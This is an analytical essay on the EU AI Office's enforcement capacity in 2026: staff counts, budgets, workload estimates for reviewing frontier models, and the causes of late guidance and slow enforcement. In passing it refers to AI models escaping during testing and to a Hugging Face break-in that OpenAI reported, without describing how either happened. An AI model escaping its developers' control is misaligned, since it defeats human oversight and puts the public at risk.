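Meanwhile the Commerce Department used a much stronger power in June, when it issued an export-control directive that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to Сизов. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

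It isn't clear who decided whether those plans were good enough. Сизов notes that the centre had not played a central role in the disputes over models' risks. If the department formally asked one of its testers to assess the plans, that tester did a regulator's technical work for a few weeks, although the centre has no powers of its own. If Lutnick relied on Anthropic's assurances, the government took two of the most advanced models off the market and put them back without involving any technical staff in the sense used here.

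### Powers and staff compared

The AI Office is in the last row for comparison, with staff figures from June 2026.

| Body | Binding power | Main technical task | Staff | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York: DIGIT | Writes rules; fines companies that don't register or pay | Reading incident reports and risk summaries | First full-time hire in September 2026; planned size unclear | Fees on large developers |
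| New York: ASSET unit | Sues for up to $1 million, then $3 million | Proving that a company broke its framework or misled people | Leader named; hiring in November 2026 | State budget |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Attorney general sues for up to $1 million per violation | Reviewing incident reports | Unclear who reads the reports | State budget |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Judging the auditors | Unclear | Unclear |
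| South Korea: Ministry of Science and ICT | Corrective orders; fines of up to 30 million won | Judging companies' risk assessments | Officials, with help from the AI Safety Institute | National budget |
| China: Cyberspace Administration | Filing before release | Checking tests of a model's answers | Number unclear | National budget |
| United States: CAISSI | None | Testing models with companies' consent | No permanent director | $10 million a year |
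| EU: AI Office | Model tests, corrective measures, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Evaluating models and judging companies' reports | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI Safety unit | EU budget |

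## How much capacity is enough

A regulator's capacity is what it can do with its staff, skills, money, computing power, access to models, legal powers and political backing. Capacity and headcount can change independently, but newspapers and politicians mostly quote headcount because it is easy to compare.

The AI Office's capacity rose when it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, without any new hires. Capacity can also fall much faster than headcount. If a unit of 40 loses its only biologist who understands how dangerous pathogens are made, headcount drops by 2.5%, but the unit can no longer judge a company's tests for biological weapons risks without outside help.

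Technical staff also need money and political backing. An engineer with no computing budget can't repeat a test, and one whose superiors want to avoid a dispute with Washington may write findings that nobody uses. Estimating how many people the AI Office needs therefore requires first deciding what they should get done.

### Staff and money since 2024

In early 2024 the Commission told member states that the AI Office needed about 100 people (Kroet, *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). By late May the plan was for 140, with about 80 still to be recruited (Kroet, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*). That implies about 60 people at the start, most of them presumably from the Commission's existing AI teams.

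Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained in December 2024 that the AI Office had only around 85 people, about 30 of them working on the Act itself (Voss, 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). The most detailed figures come from a Commission official quoted just before enforcement began (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

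| Date | Total staff | Staff closest to enforcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | No figure | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI Safety | Pisonero Hernández |
| Late July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI Safety, 34 in Regulation and Compliance | Soares |

The Office's staff grew by about 60 in nineteen months, which is respectable but slower than planned. In autumn 2025 the Office intended to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, according to Transformer, which would have brought the total to at least 160. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, and only half of them worked in the two units that enforce the law.

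The AI Office's budget is harder to determine. The EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 initially included no additional funding for the Office, so the Commission planned to take the money from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for projects in areas such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. Kroet reported that countries including Denmark, Finland and Sweden wanted to know how this would work and whether the Office would have enough staff. The best-known figure for the Office's initial budget is €46.5 million, given by the Centre for Future Generations, but it isn't clear how many years that was meant to cover. The Commission does not appear to publish a separate annual budget for the Office.

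### Reconciling 36 and 38

In the last week of July 2026, several news outlets published figures that appeared to give the size of the EU's enforcement team. Stan reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, that the EU was expanding the AI Office "with an additional 38 people". Soares also used 38, but for two different things.

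The AI Safety unit already had 38 employees. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, but the EU had not yet agreed to fund them in its 2027 budget. The Associated Press report reads as though these extra staff were about to start work.

The 36 is probably a slightly different count of the AI Safety unit. Politis gave a combined 71 for the two enforcing units, while the official's figures add up to 72, so counts from that week could differ by a person or two. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech article, mistakenly used 36 as the size of the whole enforcement staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an open letter on enforcement, also told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. She may have meant one of the units, or the people in both who work almost entirely on enforcement.

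It is harder to explain why the AI Safety unit had "over 40" people in June and 38 in July. A few people may have left, or the June figure may have included trainees or national experts on secondment. The 40 or so contract openings in the July recruitment call probably largely overlap with the 38 proposed posts, so adding the two would count many of the same posts twice.

### What 40 people can do in a year

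Suppose the AI Safety unit has 40 people. After weekends, holidays and leave, each works about 220 days a year, so the unit has about 8,800 person-days a year. The Commission hasn't published how the unit divides its time, so the shares below are assumptions.

| Work | Share | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Management, administration, hiring and training | 25% | 2,200 |
| Guidance, the Code of Practice, standards, international work | 20% | 1,760 |
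| Casework: requests for information, incidents, complaints | 25% | 2,200 |
| Reading Model Reports and testing models | 30% | 2,640 |

The next figure needed is the number of models with systemic risk, but there seems to be no official count. Soares mentions eight companies in connection with the Code of Practice: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, X and Meta. This list is a rough substitute for a count, because some of the companies may have no such model and it leaves out Chinese developers. The Code's chairs had about 5 to 15 providers in mind, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would be above the compute threshold within a few years.

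If each provider releases three such models a year, eight providers would release 24 and fifteen would release 45. A cautious reading of "hundreds" is 100.

Staff are also needed for work on each model. If two specialists need three weeks to read a Model Report properly, question the company and write down their conclusions, that takes 30 person-days. If the Office allowed the Code's usual 20 working days for testing, with three testers for each of the Code's four main risks, the testing would take 240 person-days. Planning and writing up might add 60, bringing the total for testing to 300.

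| Models a year | Days available per model | Days needed to read every report | Full evaluations with the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 110 | 720 | 6 |
| 45 | 59 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 100 | 26 | 3,000 | None |

On these assumptions, the unit could supervise the best-known developers fairly well. With 100 models, it couldn't even read all the reports. It could read 24 of them carefully and spend five days on each of the others, which would take 1,100 days in total and leave time for five evaluations. Touzet similarly recommends that the Office concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. The risk is that one of the 76 models given five days turns out to be dangerous.

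The time allowed for casework looks tighter. If a company contests a case and its experts dispute every test, the case might occupy five specialists for a year, or 1,100 person-days. Two such cases would use up all of the time allowed, and nobody would be free to respond when the next model escaped.

The calculation also treats all 40 people as interchangeable, which makes the unit look stronger than it is. Suppose two of them are specialists in biological weapons. Together they have 132 of the 2,640 days. Spending five days on the biological part of each of 24 reports would take 120 of those, leaving 12 for their own testing. Hiring two more cybersecurity specialists wouldn't reduce their workload.

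Staff could save time by having a language model read the logs and flag anything odd. But that would be awkward if the company under examination made the model, and somebody would still have to check what the model had missed.

### Where the benchmarks come from

Critics most often cite 160 people as the benchmark. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind this conclusion. AI Founders attributes the same demand to an open letter from eight think tanks, so the number may have become a shared campaign goal.

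Voss wanted a larger staff sooner, with over 200 people in the Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety units by the end of 2025. He took this number from the Commission's target for its Digital Services Act enforcement team, arguing that the Commission should be as ambitious about the AI rules. He did not estimate how much work there would be.

The Commission's own plans are smaller. In November 2025 the AI Office wanted another 53 people, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). They would take on the duties that the Omnibus would add, mainly central enforcement against certain AI systems, and run a regulatory sandbox. Because the posts were for new work, the Commission might have no more people per task than before, even if it filled them all. The 38 posts it proposed in 2026 may belong to the same plan.

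The assumptions used for the AI Safety unit give a rough estimate of how much capacity each staffing number would provide. In the table, the unit is assumed to keep its present share of the two enforcing units' combined staff, a little over half, and 100 models are assumed to need attention.

| Staff in the two units | Of whom in AI Safety | Full evaluations after reading 100 reports | Contested cases, with no time for incidents |
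|---|---|---|---|
| 72 (July 2026) | 38 | None | Nearly 2 |
| 110 (with the 38 extra posts) | 58 | 2 | Nearly 3 |
| 160 (Pour Demain) | 84 | 8 | 4 |
| 200 (Voss) | 106 | 13 | 5 |

A staff of 160 looks like a sensible minimum if the compute threshold catches 100 models a year. It would look generous for 24 models, because 84 people in the AI Safety unit could read every report and run sixteen evaluations. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore ease the Office's workload as much as hiring dozens of people, though it would not improve safety if the models it removed were dangerous.

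### The team that polices platforms

The Digital Services Act is a natural comparison because the same department, DG CONNECT, enforces it against the largest online platforms. The Commission gave its recruitment aim as 202 full-time equivalents by the end of 2025 (Virkkunen, 2025, *Answer for question E-001868/25*). Voss described the same target for the platform team, so the figure almost certainly refers to that team.

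The Commission supervises about 25 very large platforms and search engines, so its team would have roughly eight people for each if it reached its target size. The AI Office's two enforcing units have nine people for each of the eight developers mentioned earlier, but fewer than five for each if there are fifteen. The AI Office is not obviously short of staff by this measure, but its two units also write guidance for thousands of companies, help national authorities and supervise AI systems under the Omnibus.

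The platform team has other advantages that a ratio doesn't measure. Christoph notes that it could draw on years of experience enforcing EU competition law. It also gets technical help from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Joint Research Centre, where specialists study how platforms recommend and rank content. A case team that wants to know why an app keeps showing a teenager the same kind of video can ask colleagues who work almost entirely on such questions. The AI Office has to divide its technical specialists among research, guidance and cases.

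The two teams now have at least one company in common. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of interface, notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Böswald recommends that the teams connect their risk assessments and develop a common way of rating risks. This would add capacity cheaply, since a platform specialist who has studied how people use ChatGPT could save an AI Office engineer weeks of work. The teams would still need to check which information collected under one law they can use under the other.

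### The argument for a specialised core

The Commission argues that a fairly small core of specialists is enough because the companies do most of the work of assessing and reducing risks. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (AFP, Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the EU considers the Act powerful because it forces companies to do this themselves, under threat of massive fines or even bans. A tax office works in a similar way. It has far fewer accountants than the companies it taxes, but most companies still file returns because it might check them.

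The core staff can also draw on expertise from ENISA, the Scientific Panel and contractors. According to a news digest by Best Practice AI, the Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI in July 2026 that would enable the EU to evaluate advanced models and provide secure places to test them. If the plan works, the AI Office could use those laboratories instead of building its own.

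In the worked estimate, the AI Safety unit could do six capability evaluations a year for the 24 models on its own, or nineteen if contractors did 200 of the 300 days of work that each one takes. At €1,000 a day, the Commission's €9 million testing tender would buy 9,000 days of work, enough for the contractors' share of 45 such evaluations over the life of the contracts. The real number would be lower because some of the money must pay for software.

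But officials still have to read the reports, plan the tests and defend the results, and the estimate leaves the least room for these tasks. The AI Office often has only the company's own logs to work from, with no equivalent of the bank records that a tax office can use to catch a false return.

The Commission evidently sees a limit too, because it justified the 38 extra posts as necessary to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". The specialised core is a good model for supervising a dozen companies that mostly cooperate, but it would quickly be overstretched if two of them fought enforcement.

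### What the New York Times found

On 27 September 2026 the *New York Times* published an investigation by Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang, based on more than 20 interviews. In Uuk's summary, they found that the gap between policymaking and technology had become one of the widest ever, and that the AI Act had gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale. Fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, the EU had delayed important rules for high-risk systems, and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. The AI Safety unit had only about 40 people, and the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

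They also reported that the legal status of the Hugging Face break-in was unclear. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten regulation, given the harm it might do to Europe if other countries didn't follow.

The investigation therefore attributes the alleged failures to staffing, law and politics. That is probably right as a general description, but it doesn't show what to fix first, so each failure needs to be examined separately. More engineers wouldn't change which tests the Act covers, and even a clearer law wouldn't make a nervous commissioner sign a decision.

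### Late guidance

The case that there was a staff shortage is strongest for the guidance of 2024 and 2025. Voss complained that companies had waited months for a template for summarising their training data, and that only a small team was working on the Code of Practice. The Commission began consulting on the banned uses of AI only three months before the bans took effect, and published its guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after they did. With about 30 people working on the whole Act, delays like these aren't surprising.

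Some other delays fit this explanation badly. Applications to join the Advisory Forum, a body of companies, researchers and civil society groups that advises on the Act, closed in September 2025. In spring 2026, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* objected that the Commission was taking too long to set up the forum. Choosing its members requires some administrative work and a decision, but very little work from engineers.

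Parliament and the Council chose to delay the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were late. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU had only gained more time. A larger AI Office might have helped the standards bodies a little, but it couldn't have written the standards for them.

The dates on internal drafts would show which explanation is right in each case. If specialists finished a set of guidelines in March and the Commission published it in July, the delay came from consultation, translation or political approval. If nobody started drafting until June because the same four people were busy with the Code, the Office needed more people. EU residents can ask the Commission for these drafts, though it may refuse to release them.

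### Slow enforcement

The Commission didn't enforce the model providers' duties in their first year because it had no power to. Once it had that power, it took about three weeks to send the formal requests that Mätzler described, which isn't slow for a public body, especially in August.

Criticism of the Commission's response to the summer's incidents is fairer. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, but the Commission's formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic became public only in October. Uuk reports that Voss, who belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, called enforcement "not on the level" he would like and said the Commission's working methods didn't suit such fast-moving events.

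Legal doubts may explain part of that delay. Besides the dispute over testing before release, it is unclear how far the Act requires companies to report such incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the AI Office, but warns against concluding too quickly that the Act prompted the disclosure. If reporting isn't clearly compulsory, the Office has a weaker basis for punishing a late report. The Office also needs separate rules of procedure for cases about AI systems. Those rules were still a draft when the Future of Life Institute commented on them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.

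Political caution is also a plausible explanation. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reported that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. According to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed an open letter urging von der Leyen and Virkkunen to make full use of the AI Act's powers. The signatories probably doubted that the Commission would do so without pressure.

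But the Google fine is also evidence against this explanation, because a Commission too afraid of Washington to enforce its laws would be very unlikely to have imposed it. The Commission may still be more cautious under the AI Act, where the rules are new and it is less sure of winning in court.

The causes should leave different traces:

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | Replies wait unread, whether the company is American, Chinese or European |
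| Legal limits | Cases about models already on sale advance, while those about escapes during testing stall |
| Political choice | Specialists finish their findings but superiors hold them back, mostly in cases against American companies |

Nobody outside the Commission can check most of this yet. As a useful first step, the AI Office could publish how many replies it has received, how many its specialists have assessed and how long the assessments took, without naming any company.

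### No known fine

The lack of a fine by December 2026 is the weakest evidence of a shortage, though it is the easiest failure to publicize. Four months would be remarkably quick to complete the steps that must come before a fine.

The platform team had more staff but took much longer. The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the team opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. Christoph notes that none of these proceedings led to a fine in the first year. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X, came in December 2025, about two years after the Commission opened the case. At the same pace, the first fine for a model provider would come around the end of 2028.

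The AI Office compares less well with the platform team on opening proceedings. The platform team opened its first case about four months after the duties began. The AI Office has had its powers for about as long without announcing a case, even though it had a year of informal contact with the companies beforehand. If it still has no open case by the summer of 2027, the time needed for procedure will no longer be a good excuse. Touzet would judge it sooner, because she expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years".

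A case about misleading answers could move faster than one about a model's safety. If the Office had caught a company in a clear falsehood and done nothing for a year, a staff shortage would be a poor explanation for the delay.

Staffing is also partly a political choice. If the 38 proposed employees were all contract agents starting at grade 13 or 14, their basic pay would total €2.0 million to €2.3 million a year, about a quarter of the value of the testing tender. Allowances, offices and computing would add to that, but the total would still be small for the EU. If Parliament and the member states leave the posts out of the 2027 budget, they could not fairly blame the AI Office for being short of staff.
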